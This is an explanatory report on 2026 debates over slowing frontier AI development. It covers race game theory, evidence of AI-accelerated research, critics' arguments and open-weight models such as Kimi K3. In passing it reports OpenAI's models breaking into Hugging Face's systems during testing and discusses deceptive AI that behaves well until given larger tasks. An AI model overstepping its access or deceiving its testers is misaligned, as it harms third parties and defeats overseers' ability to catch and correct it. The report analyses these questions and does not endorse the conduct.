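- Brandon Houghton of OpenAI warns that rules covering only public models could push the most advanced work into private systems, where few people can examine it.

The total therefore measures support for preparing to slow down. Nobody knows how many signers would vote to do it.

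### Why no company wants to go first

Axios describes the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle in game theory. Suppose two companies each choose whether to slow down or race. The table shows how good each outcome would be for each company, on an invented scale where higher is better.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
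| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B slows down, A gets 3 by slowing down too, but 4 by racing into the lead. If B races, A gets 1 by slowing down and 2 by keeping up. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. They both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both slowed down.

An agreement to slow down needs a way to detect cheating (verification) and a way to penalize it (enforcement), because each company gains by breaking a mere promise. Suppose inspectors have a probability *p* of catching a company that races, and a regulator fines a company *F* points if it is caught. Against a rival that slows down, racing brings 4 − *pF* on average, compared with 3 for slowing down. Against a rival that races, it brings 2 − *pF*, compared with 1. In both cases, slowing down is the better choice when *pF* is greater than 1. The fine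 must therefore exceed 2 points if inspectors catch half of all cheats and 10 points if they catch one in ten, and no fine is large enough if they catch none.

This is why the signers ask for technical tools as well as rules. Thezvi mentions a finding that a model's internal calculations are exactly reproducible if a company reports enough detail about them. Inspectors could in principle rerun a sample and compare the results, which would expose a false report but not an unreported data centre.

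Companies also have a legal reason to involve the government. Rivals that agree to hold back a product may be breaking competition law, and Stephanie Chan of Google named antitrust rules as one of the obstacles.

The race may not be a prisoner's dilemma, because racing alone is worth 4 only if the winner can control what it has built. Jon Wolverton of Google commented that the technology could easily harm its creators as much as anyone else. If the two 4s in the table become 2s, each company does best by matching its rival, whether the rival slows down or races. Companies in that position need good evidence that the others are slowing down, not fines, which fits some signers' hope that simply making their shared worry public would help. The original payoffs still apply to executives who think catastrophe is unlikely, so a pact would probably need enforcement as well as trust. Mark Zuckerberg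 of Meta denies that there is a dilemma, because he thinks each company already has reason to move at a safe pace.

### Would China join?

In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said America cannot pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes him as adding that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead.

This is a good objection to an American slowdown that China does not match. Many signers agree, which is why they ask for an international effort. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wants the United States to keep its lead and opposes slowing down while competitors advance. Alex Zhao, also of OpenAI, thinks that American companies could coordinate fairly easily and that an arms race with China is the larger danger.

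Bessent's argument about China is a weaker objection to developing the tools for slowing down. He treats China's decision as fixed, but an official in Beijing could say the same about America, and then both countries would race even if both preferred a verified agreement. Michael Thiessen of Google believes China has signalled that it wants to cooperate on safety. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks a deal between the two countries would be enough to begin with. None of the three offers much evidence of what China would accept. Offering China a deal that includes inspections would be a better test than relying on their opinions.

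Precedents are only partly encouraging. Nolan reports that some experts have in mind nuclear arms control, which shows that rivals can accept limits and inspections. Ullas Gargi of Meta cites the treaty that protected the ozone layer. That comparison is rather generous, because manufacturers could switch to other chemicals, but there is no obvious substitute for having the best AI.

The signers have no complete answer if China refuses. American companies could still slow down together and stay ahead, as long as the delay was shorter than their lead. The policy researcher Tim Fist suggests enforcing chip export controls better, which could help preserve that lead. But Axios notes that Chinese open-weight models are closing the gap, so the time gained might be short.

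### How much AI research does AI already do?

The companies publish some evidence on this, and it is mixed. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person. But they did very little high-level planning, and more than half of their successes on tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

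OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), on 18 November. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents completed 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the completion rate rose from 13% to 35%. The median researcher was using $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

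The increase is real, but researchers also changed which tasks they handed over. If they learned not to hand over tasks the agents couldn't do, the success rate would have risen even if the models hadn't improved. Interviewees complained about the agents' research judgement and about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind the recent model GPT-6 Astra, though they thought AI had contributed important insights to its successor.

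The "jagged" in the title refers to the agents' uneven performance. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. This unevenness limits how much the whole research process can speed up. If AI makes half of a 100-day project ten times faster and leaves the other half unchanged, the project takes 55 days, which is about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the first half took no time, the speed would only double. OpenAI similarly said in September that research has many potential bottlenecks, so overall progress probably won't keep up with its measures of agent activity.

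The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from Anthropic, where METR estimated that the pace of progress had roughly doubled. METR's staff spent eleven weeks there and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). On a benchmark index, Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make some of the acceleration an illusion, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

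Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. Anthropic's public report in August had described the speed-up from AI as "not yet" a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) contrasts this with METR's calculation of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. The public wording was accurate, but few readers would have guessed that the figure could be so close to two.

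Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks popular forecasts of runaway progress are badly wrong. These forecasts often rely on METR's measure of how long a task (in human working time) an AI can complete with a given reliability. Extrapolating that measure to the best models in September gives almost 27 hours at 80% reliability. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that this is 133 times the figure implied by OpenAI's own records and 177 times the figure for Google, which would make the real figures about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

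Both numbers can be correct, because benchmark tasks are tidier than office work. Some of the tasks researchers give the agents may also be impossible, which would make the agents look worse than they are. But Naam's comparison is a good reason to distrust forecasts that treat benchmark tasks as a stand-in for research. METR has been trying to improve its benchmarks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure.

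An agent that finishes half of its longer assignments is very useful to a researcher who can throw away the failures, but it is nowhere near able to run a laboratory. The evidence supports the letter's claim that automation could soon speed up research a lot, but it does not show that a runaway speedup has begun. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

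### The September proposals

In the autumn, executives began to propose mechanisms for slowing down. On 6 September, Pachocki (2026) published *An Alien Mind*, which included a section on pacing self-improvement. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki believed no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer, and that he called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

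OpenAI also published a policy post that month, in which Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, supported national safety requirements, common tests, rules for reporting incidents and shared measures of progress towards self-improvement. He promised to work for international agreement on when development should slow or stop. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, was unimpressed. Axios reports that he pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits.

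Amodei's essay a few days later gave the most detailed plan. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) describes the essay's best-known proposal, that frontier companies give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. Anthropic and OpenAI committed to this. Amodei also wanted the companies to coordinate with help from democratic governments, and wanted those governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

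Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was correct, and Musk wrote "Dario is right". Satya Nadella of Microsoft liked the idea of embedded evaluators but did not want a handful of companies in control. Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang of Nvidia rejected a coordinated slowdown.

METR's work at Anthropic, which began before the essay, shows the limits of such access. The evaluators saw a lot and were free to publish their main conclusions, but a rival deciding whether to slow down would have had to take their word for most of the evidence. Companies need verification because they fear helping competitors, and the same fear makes them reluctant to reveal what verification requires. They might solve this by accepting the verdict of evaluators they all trust, without seeing one another's secrets.

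### Has any company slowed down?

No AI company seems to have slowed down for long. The best evidence of a company speeding up concerns Anthropic, whose chief executive has the most detailed plan for a slowdown. AP (2026) reported METR's finding under a headline about Anthropic accelerating "amid slowdown calls". The payoff table predicts this behavior from a company that sincerely wants everyone to slow down, but a company that only wanted to look responsible would behave the same way. Altman has made clear that he expects progress to remain rapid, though slower than it could have been.

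The US government has also delayed some products. Nolan reports that export controls forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. But a company may still be able to use a model it can't offer customers for research, where the signers expect the acceleration to happen.

OpenAI voluntarily paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. It stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error that rewards success at tasks) on the latest models it intended to release while it strengthened its security and monitoring. The pause was probably expensive, but it was narrow, and GPT-6 Astra was on sale by early September.

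On 7 August OpenAI found preliminary signs that Astra might have critical cyberattack abilities, and it restricted work on the model to more secure systems. In the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Researchers moved to other models, whose share rose enough to offset about 85% of the fall. By OpenAI's percentages, the total fell by only about 2%. A pacing agreement that restricted particular models could easily have the same result, so an agreement would probably have to limit total computing power or set rules for how companies use the computing power they free up.

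## Why do other technologists think the alarm is mistaken?

Technologists who reject the alarm agree on little else. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to matter as much as electricity did, but to spread slowly enough for people to stay in charge. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's social consequences, think talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI companies are already doing to people. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia think each company can find a safe pace by itself. Gebru would restrain the companies that Zuckerberg and Huang want to leave alone, so evidence for one of these views can count against another.

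### AI as a "normal technology"

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species, beyond human control. They also call electricity and the internet "normal," so they don't mean that AI is minor. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan compared AI with the industrial revolution and added, "We're not AI skeptics."

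They argue first that new AI methods take time to spread from the laboratory into the economy. Somebody has to turn a method into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations have to rearrange their work around it. Better models don't remove the delays in the later steps. Electric dynamos did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines. Self-driving cars needed two decades of cautious trials because a crash can kill someone, whereas the program AlphaZero could lose chess games harmlessly and taught itself to play in hours.

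Narayanan and Kapoor then separate capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. A system may be capable of running a bank, but it has no power over the bank until someone gives it access to the accounts. They accept that capability will probably keep growing, and want to stop capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power. People who fear superintelligence generally doubt that anyone can do this, so they concentrate on giving powerful systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer ordinary engineering: giving a system only the access its task requires, monitoring and auditing it, and installing circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a limit.

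They also expect people to be cautious about giving AI power. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI whose goal is to make paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more of them. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it stole them or ignored traffic laws, its owners would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with a factory.

A deceptive system could behave well on small jobs and wait for a large one to misbehave. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem", and expect better AI to help people detect it. This is the weakest step in their argument. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google doubts that current tests could catch a deceptive system.

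In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". That claim also looks weaker since 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was still testing them. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that stricter conventional security, the kind of defence they recommend, might have contained the models.

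Their approach to misuse is similar. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, so training it to refuse bad requests will either block honest users or miss criminals. They would rather strengthen the defences an attack has to get past, such as email filters, software updates and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. They call this general approach resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it.

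The alternative is nonproliferation, which means limiting who can have powerful AI. It partly worked for nuclear weapons because bombs need enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent bottleneck. In *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that widely available models are at most a few months behind the best. Restrictions would therefore gain little time. They would also leave many products dependent on a few models, so a single flaw could affect all of them.

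### Which steps need slow adoption?

People often treat the whole argument as a bet that AI will spread slowly. Only some of it is.

| Claim | Does it depend on slow adoption? |
|---|---|
| AI will transform jobs and the economy over decades | Yes, almost entirely |
| Regulators can stop companies from competing by neglecting safety | Yes, because rapid adoption could leave regulators too late |
| People can keep capable systems from gaining too much power | Partly, because people need time to test systems on small jobs first |
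| Society can withstand criminals who use AI | No, it depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more |
| Resilience works better than restricting access | No, it depends partly on capable models becoming available quickly |

The last two rows matter most for safety. The journalist Derek Thompson called the original essay one of the best pieces of writing on AI, but then asked, "But what if it's wrong?" He accepts its account of jobs but not of danger. Kapoor and Narayanan concede in their reply that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. A hospital may take years to change its procedures, but a criminal can download a new model and attack the hospital the same day.

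Kapoor and Narayanan answer that defenders have coped with such tools before. Programs that search software for flaws have been far better at it than unaided people for years, and they are free to anyone. Defenders gained more from these programs than attackers did, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. But Kapoor and Narayanan admit that early internet worms completely upset the balance for a while, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are now at real risk.

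They also admit that the US government is bad at the patient, coordinated work that resilience requires. This weakens their case more than they acknowledge. If real governments would enforce restrictions badly, those restrictions should be compared with resilience as real governments would carry it out, which may be late and underfunded.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, makes a different objection, that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, this doesn't show that they will stay gradual. Unlike electricity, AI might design better versions of itself. The blogger Scott Alexander also considers this recursive self-improvement a central point of disagreement, and was surprised that the original essay barely mentioned it.

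Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an AI can't remove obstacles outside itself by improving its own design; a better model still has to wait for a clinical trial, for example. But in a footnote to their guide they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that self-improvement would make this more likely. More recently, Narayanan has argued that people should keep enough control points in AI research to oversee it, and that a fully closed loop, in which AI builds its successors without human involvement, is a better target for regulation than the computing power a company uses. His position is now close to that of the staff who signed the July letter, though he thinks the loop is much further off than many of them do.

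### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Gebru, Bender and their colleagues complained that the 2023 pause letter left out present harms. A more serious charge is that talk of extinction makes those harms worse. A *Nature* editorial, excerpted by the AI Now Institute, describes two ways this could happen.

Some critics argue that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race for it, which sends investment to technology companies and makes regulation look like a way to lose. They also argue that company executives and technologists end up dominating the discussion, while other people affected by AI are left out. Amba Kak, who directs the institute, described industry letters as "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert in this conversation".

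Both mechanisms are plausible, and the July letter fits Kak's description well, because almost all of its signers worked for four companies. Scott Bessent's refusal to pause while China continues illustrates the racing logic. Someone who believes AI will bring enormous power can conclude that the safest course is to get it first.

There is less support for the claim that alarm weakens regulation. *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that momentum for regulation grew in September 2026 after Jacob Coxon's warning on leaving Anthropic. Huang, who opposes new laws, also rejects the alarm. The surveys of AI researchers don't suggest that people can worry about only one thing at a time. But a legislature's time is more limited than a person's capacity for worry, so the critics may still be right about particular bills.

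This critique resembles the normal-technology view but is distinct from it. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, points out that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes and environmental damage. Narayanan and Kapoor think that inequality, surveillance and concentrated power become far more important than catastrophe if AI is a normal technology.

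The two groups differ more over what to do with the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor want useful AI to spread, with help from governments. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) criticises people who treat existing institutions as fixed, and gives resistance to self-driving cars as an example. Some critics of AI reject even the vocabulary. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, the education writer Audrey Watters (2026) objects to the word "normal".

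The critique of corporate power is also stronger without the claim that AI's abilities are mostly hype. Gebru's demand for accountability becomes more urgent if AI is powerful, because a few companies would then control something that governments, employers and armies may come to depend on, rather than just an overpriced product.

### Can markets set a safe pace?

On 15 September 2026, a few days after Dario Amodei published his plan for a coordinated slowdown, Zuckerberg (2026) argued that companies already have good reasons to be careful. Customers won't want agents that don't do what they ask, so a company that neglects alignment "will fall behind". Companies also face "significant liability" if their models cause harm. He said Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months to work on safety and security, without first asking rivals to do the same.

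Huang made a similar case that day. He argued that companies should pause to fix any safety problem they notice, but should otherwise "run as fast as they can" (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez). Huamani reports that Huang also claimed market forces are sufficient and "we don't need any new laws".

The best version of this argument is that companies know their own systems better than regulators do, and that one company can fix a fault without waiting for an international agreement. Self-driving cars offer some support. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that Waymo was cautious and became the leader, while its more aggressive competitor Cruise headed for closure and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They think safety was part of the reason. But Cruise fell behind partly because it lost its licence, so one of the best examples of the market rewarding safety also depended partly on regulators.

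Customers mainly punish the failures that hurt them. An agent that writes good phishing emails does what the criminal using it wants. OpenAI's models harmed Hugging Face, and they could have done so whether or not it was OpenAI's customer. Steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies all once competed by neglecting safety, because they could pass the cost of accidents to other people and buyers couldn't easily judge which company was careful. Regulation made the companies bear more of that cost.

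Liability is supposed to do the same thing, but it stops working when the damage exceeds what the company is worth. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $20 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $20 billion, but the company can lose only what it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $1 billion. A $5 billion safeguard that removes the danger would benefit society but cost the company more than it saved. If courts could trace the damage to the company only half the time, its expected loss would fall to $500 million, and if the damage were human extinction, nobody would be left to sue.

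Tracing harm is often difficult even when the damage is small enough to compensate. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast cars with social media, where researchers still dispute which harms the feeds cause. Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg’s race to the bottom*, accuses Zuckerberg of building addictive social networks with little thought for the consequences. That record is relevant because it concerns the same company responding to the same kinds of incentive, though it doesn't make his argument false.

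Competition adds to the problem, because a careless rival may win customers for years before anything goes wrong. Industry insiders told Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, that the race may be incompatible with safety. The Muse delay is evidence that a company will accept some commercial disadvantage without a treaty. It is weaker evidence that a company would hold back on recursive self-improvement, because it can delay a consumer product without delaying its internal research.

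Zuckerberg addresses that too, by promising to use a "significant majority" of Meta's computing power to serve people rather than to race towards self-improvement. If every company did this, the result would look a lot like pacing. But the promise leaves room for a large research programme, and rivals would have to trust Meta to keep it.

Amodei's best reply was that companies would have plenty to do even if models stopped improving, because he estimated that they are getting perhaps 5% or 10% of the value they could get from existing AI. Narayanan and Kapoor use slow adoption to argue for calm, but it also means that companies would lose less from a slowdown.

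### What can AI actually do in late 2026?

The sceptics' case also rests on facts about AI's abilities, and some of those facts have changed quickly. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 to test AI agents on real, paid freelance projects. A project counts as a success if the agent's result is judged at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports a success rate of 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

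That is more than a sixteenfold increase in about a year, which makes it hard to keep claiming that AI can only pass exams. It doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who expected capabilities to improve and adoption to lag. Fable also failed on nearly six projects in ten. Freelance projects usually come with a written brief, whereas much of an office job is working out what needs to be done.

Epoch AI, a research group, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and reported the results in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). No model met the standard Epoch expects of its staff on any task. Fable averaged about 82% against that standard and Astra 65%. The models tended to rely on their first attempts, had trouble picking out the key findings, and preferred their own output to better human work. A model that gets most of every task right can save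 a lot of time, but someone still has to find the errors. This is one employer's judgement of its own kind of work, but it fits a remark by the AI researcher François Chollet, quoted by Thompson, that AI cannot yet do any 2022 job from end to end.

The sceptics' case is much weaker in mathematics. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The theorem, an open problem since the late 1970s, shows that no efficient formula-like procedure can do one simple-looking calculation on a grid of numbers. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics, appeared the same month.

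These results are more than a rearrangement of old text. They also count somewhat against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would "blow past human performance" in relatively few intellectual tasks, since research mathematics is an impressive addition to the list. But mathematics suits AI unusually well. A computer can check a proof, a failed attempt harms nobody, and nobody has to wait for a patient to recover or a factory to move its machines.

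Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between how well AI does work that is easy to verify and how well it does open-ended work. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. The same gap would explain how a model can settle a famous conjecture and still write a report that Epoch wouldn't accept from an employee. These results don't show how long the gap will last.

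The evidence on employment is less clear. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America, which is roughly what we would expect if adoption were slow. But a November report from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if the pre-pandemic trend had continued, and named AI as a possible cause. Layoff figures would not show the effect of employers quietly stopping hiring.

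### The forecast about code

In March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That November, The Star's article *Technologists to AI cheerleaders* dismissed the prediction as overenthusiastic salesmanship and said it was "clearly not coming true".

The deadline passed in September. In October Amodei said the prediction had come true inside Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with, a far narrower claim than one about all code. The article was right that the prediction had failed for the software industry as a whole.

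A year later, the dismissal of Amodei's prediction looks much worse. Narayanan, who has no reason to favor Amodei, writes that many companies and teams have now "basically hit" the point where AI writes about 100% of their code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that AI writes most production code at Google, though people still steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Nobody has a reliable figure for code worldwide. Amodei was wrong about the date, but it was a larger mistake to conclude from the missed deadline that AI wouldn't soon write most code at leading companies.

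Narayanan reports that companies using AI to write code ship software moderately faster, that the benefits to users are unclear, and that the companies still need engineers. People had expected software output to explode and engineers to become obsolete. This is good evidence for his distinction between automating a task and transforming an industry. But programmers changed how they work within about two years, whereas he and Kapoor had told readers to think in decades. Software may be a special case, because programmers, unlike hospitals, can try a new tool the day it comes out and often test its work in seconds.

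## What open and independent alternatives are being built, and how independent are they?

A person with a good laptop can now run a useful AI model that no company can switch off. But the most capable of these models need a server that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and most of the groups that train them rely on Nvidia's chips and on money from investors, a large company or a government.

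People often have practical reasons for using open models. A hospital can keep patients' records on its own computers instead of sending them to an AI company. A business can choose among several companies that host the same model, and it can't lose access to a model it has downloaded. Anthropic's customers, by contrast, lost access to two models for several weeks this year because of US export controls.

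Others support open AI on principle. Richard Stallman launched the free software movement in 1983 because he thought people should be free to run, study, change and share the programs they use, and many programmers want the same freedoms with AI. Open weights provide only some of these freedoms, because the developer may still keep the training data secret and restrict use through the licence.

### Models that companies give away

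Companies that publish their models' weights usually earn money in other ways. Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, charges people to use its Kimi models on servers it pays for, which most customers find easier than running the models themselves. Free weights also attract developers who might not otherwise try an unfamiliar company's product. Nvidia publishes models too, and Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, points out that wider use of open models could increase Nvidia's chip sales.

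DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba in China also publish their models' weights. So does Mistral in Paris, which appeals to European customers who don't want to depend on American companies. Reflection AI, an American startup, raised $2 billion in October 2025 to build open-weight models, though it had not yet released one.

People who rely on these releases can keep the old weights, but they depend on the company to publish new ones. Meta's Llama models were the usual choice for open-weight work until 2024, but Epoch AI lists Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026, as available only through the company's own service. Alibaba also released Qwen 3.6 Plus only through its own service.

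### Models that outsiders can rebuild

Scientists often need more than a model's weights. If a model solves a hard problem, a researcher may want to know whether it had already seen the answer, and the surest way to find out is to search the training data.

EleutherAI, which began in 2020 as a group of volunteers trying to reproduce GPT-3, publishes its data and code partly for this reason. In 2023 it released its Pythia models with 154 snapshots from the training of each, so that researchers could see when a model learned a skill or memorised a passage. Ai2's Olmo models are more recent and more capable. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a publicly funded model of the same kind whose larger version has 70 billion parameters. Its developers left out websites that had opted out of AI training, and outsiders can check this.

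Some governments also want a model that works well in their own language and that no foreign company controls. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 250-billion-parameter model that its developers call "a Korean sovereign AI". In their tests of Korean office work, it did about as well as a DeepSeek model more than six times its size. The developers chose the tests, but the result suggests that a country can get a model suited to its needs without matching the best models at everything.

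All of these projects have had large backers. EleutherAI trained early models on computers lent by Google and the cloud company CoreWeave. Apertus was trained on a public supercomputer built with Nvidia chips. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia awarded Ai2 $152 million for open models. If a backer withdraws, anyone can continue the work from the published data and code, but they will need another backer.

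### An American argument for open models

Nathan Lambert launched the ATOM Project, short for American Truly Open Models, in August 2025 to push for far more US spending on this kind of work. He was working on Olmo at Ai2 at the time, so he had a professional interest in the cause. Supporters include Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, and Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI.

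ATOM's supporters argue that academics need models they can take apart and retrain, and that by 2025 the best ones were Chinese. Much of the research on reinforcement learning with checkable answers, then the field's most exciting topic, used Alibaba's Qwen models. Developers also often adapt open models for particular purposes. Qwen accounted for more than 40% of the new language model adaptations published on Hugging Face each month, while Llama's share had fallen from nearly 50% in late 2024 to 15%. ATOM's supporters expect talent and influence to follow the models, so they want several American labs to have at least 10,000 leading chips each.

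The figures show that researchers were choosing Chinese models, but not that their research suffered. A student can learn a lot about reinforcement learning from Qwen, so ATOM also relies on worries about hidden backdoors, censored answers and Chinese companies selling below cost to drive out competitors. Those are reasons to want an American alternative, and the worry about backdoors is also a reason to publish the training data. But Qwen and DeepSeek became popular without publishing their training data, so their success is weak evidence that America needs *fully* open models to compete.

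ATOM also argues that spreading the money over many small projects would not produce a leading model. That is probably right, and it limits how independent a leading open model can be, since very few organisations can pay for 10,000 of the best chips. By November 2025, ATOM counted roughly 20 American labs and 20 Chinese labs releasing good open models, but many of the American models were smaller and had more restrictive licences.

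### Kimi K3

China's lead in open models became an urgent political question on 16 July 2026, when Moonshot launched Kimi K3. Customers could immediately use the model through Moonshot's service, and the company published the weights on 27 July. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters. The largest rival open model, DeepSeek's V4-Pro, had 1.6 trillion, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open AI model*.

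K3 came close to the best closed models on many tests and beat them on some. On Arena, a site that ranks models by which answers people prefer, it ranked above Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). In Moonshot's own comparison on nine coding benchmarks, K3 beat Sol on seven and Fable on three. One of the wins over Fable is doubtful because Fable switched to a fallback on 35% of the tasks, which Moonshot acknowledges may have lowered Fable's score.

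Washington had several reasons for alarm. American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind (Axios, *China just erased America's AI lead*, 2026). In the spring, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). K3 appeared to be much closer. It also cost 40% less than Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and no government could recall its weights once they were public. People disagree about whether that makes the world more dangerous.

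K3 also raised doubts about whether America's export controls were working. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with restricted Nvidia chips and using more of those chips in Thailand. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that he also accused the company of covertly training K3 on Fable's outputs. Six days later neither Moonshot nor Nvidia had publicly addressed the chip allegations, according to the commentary *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026).

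Government testers soon found that K3 was much weaker than the best American models at cyberattacks. In *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. The strongest American models turned an average of 20 into attacks that could run any code the attacker chose, while K3 turned none. On a simulated company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so customers may not be able to get the same results.

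K3 was still better at hacking than GLM-5.2, the strongest open model before it. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi adds that a preliminary, unofficial score put K3 exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. K3 was a very good model, but Axios' headline claim that China had "erased" America's lead was wrong.

The licence also requires a company that sells access to models to make a separate agreement with Moonshot if its revenue exceeds $20 million in a year, so K3 doesn't meet the free software movement's standard. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, credits Moonshot with calling the model "open weight" rather than "open source". Seven companies were offering K3 on the day the weights came out, so customers could already choose another supplier, but most charged the same price as Moonshot.

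### How far behind are the open models?

Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models in time. If an open model released in October matches the best closed model of the previous April, it is six months behind.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page has the latest estimates. Averaged over several kinds of ability, open models were four months behind between January and May 2026. Epoch calculated that before K3 came out, and closed models have also improved since. In October it estimated a gap of six to seven months in hacking ability, based on Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Other estimates are larger:

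| Who measured | What they compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Overall ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Reasoning about furniture assembly, September 2026 | About 7 months |
| CAISI | Overall ability of DeepSeek V4, April 2026 | About 8 months |

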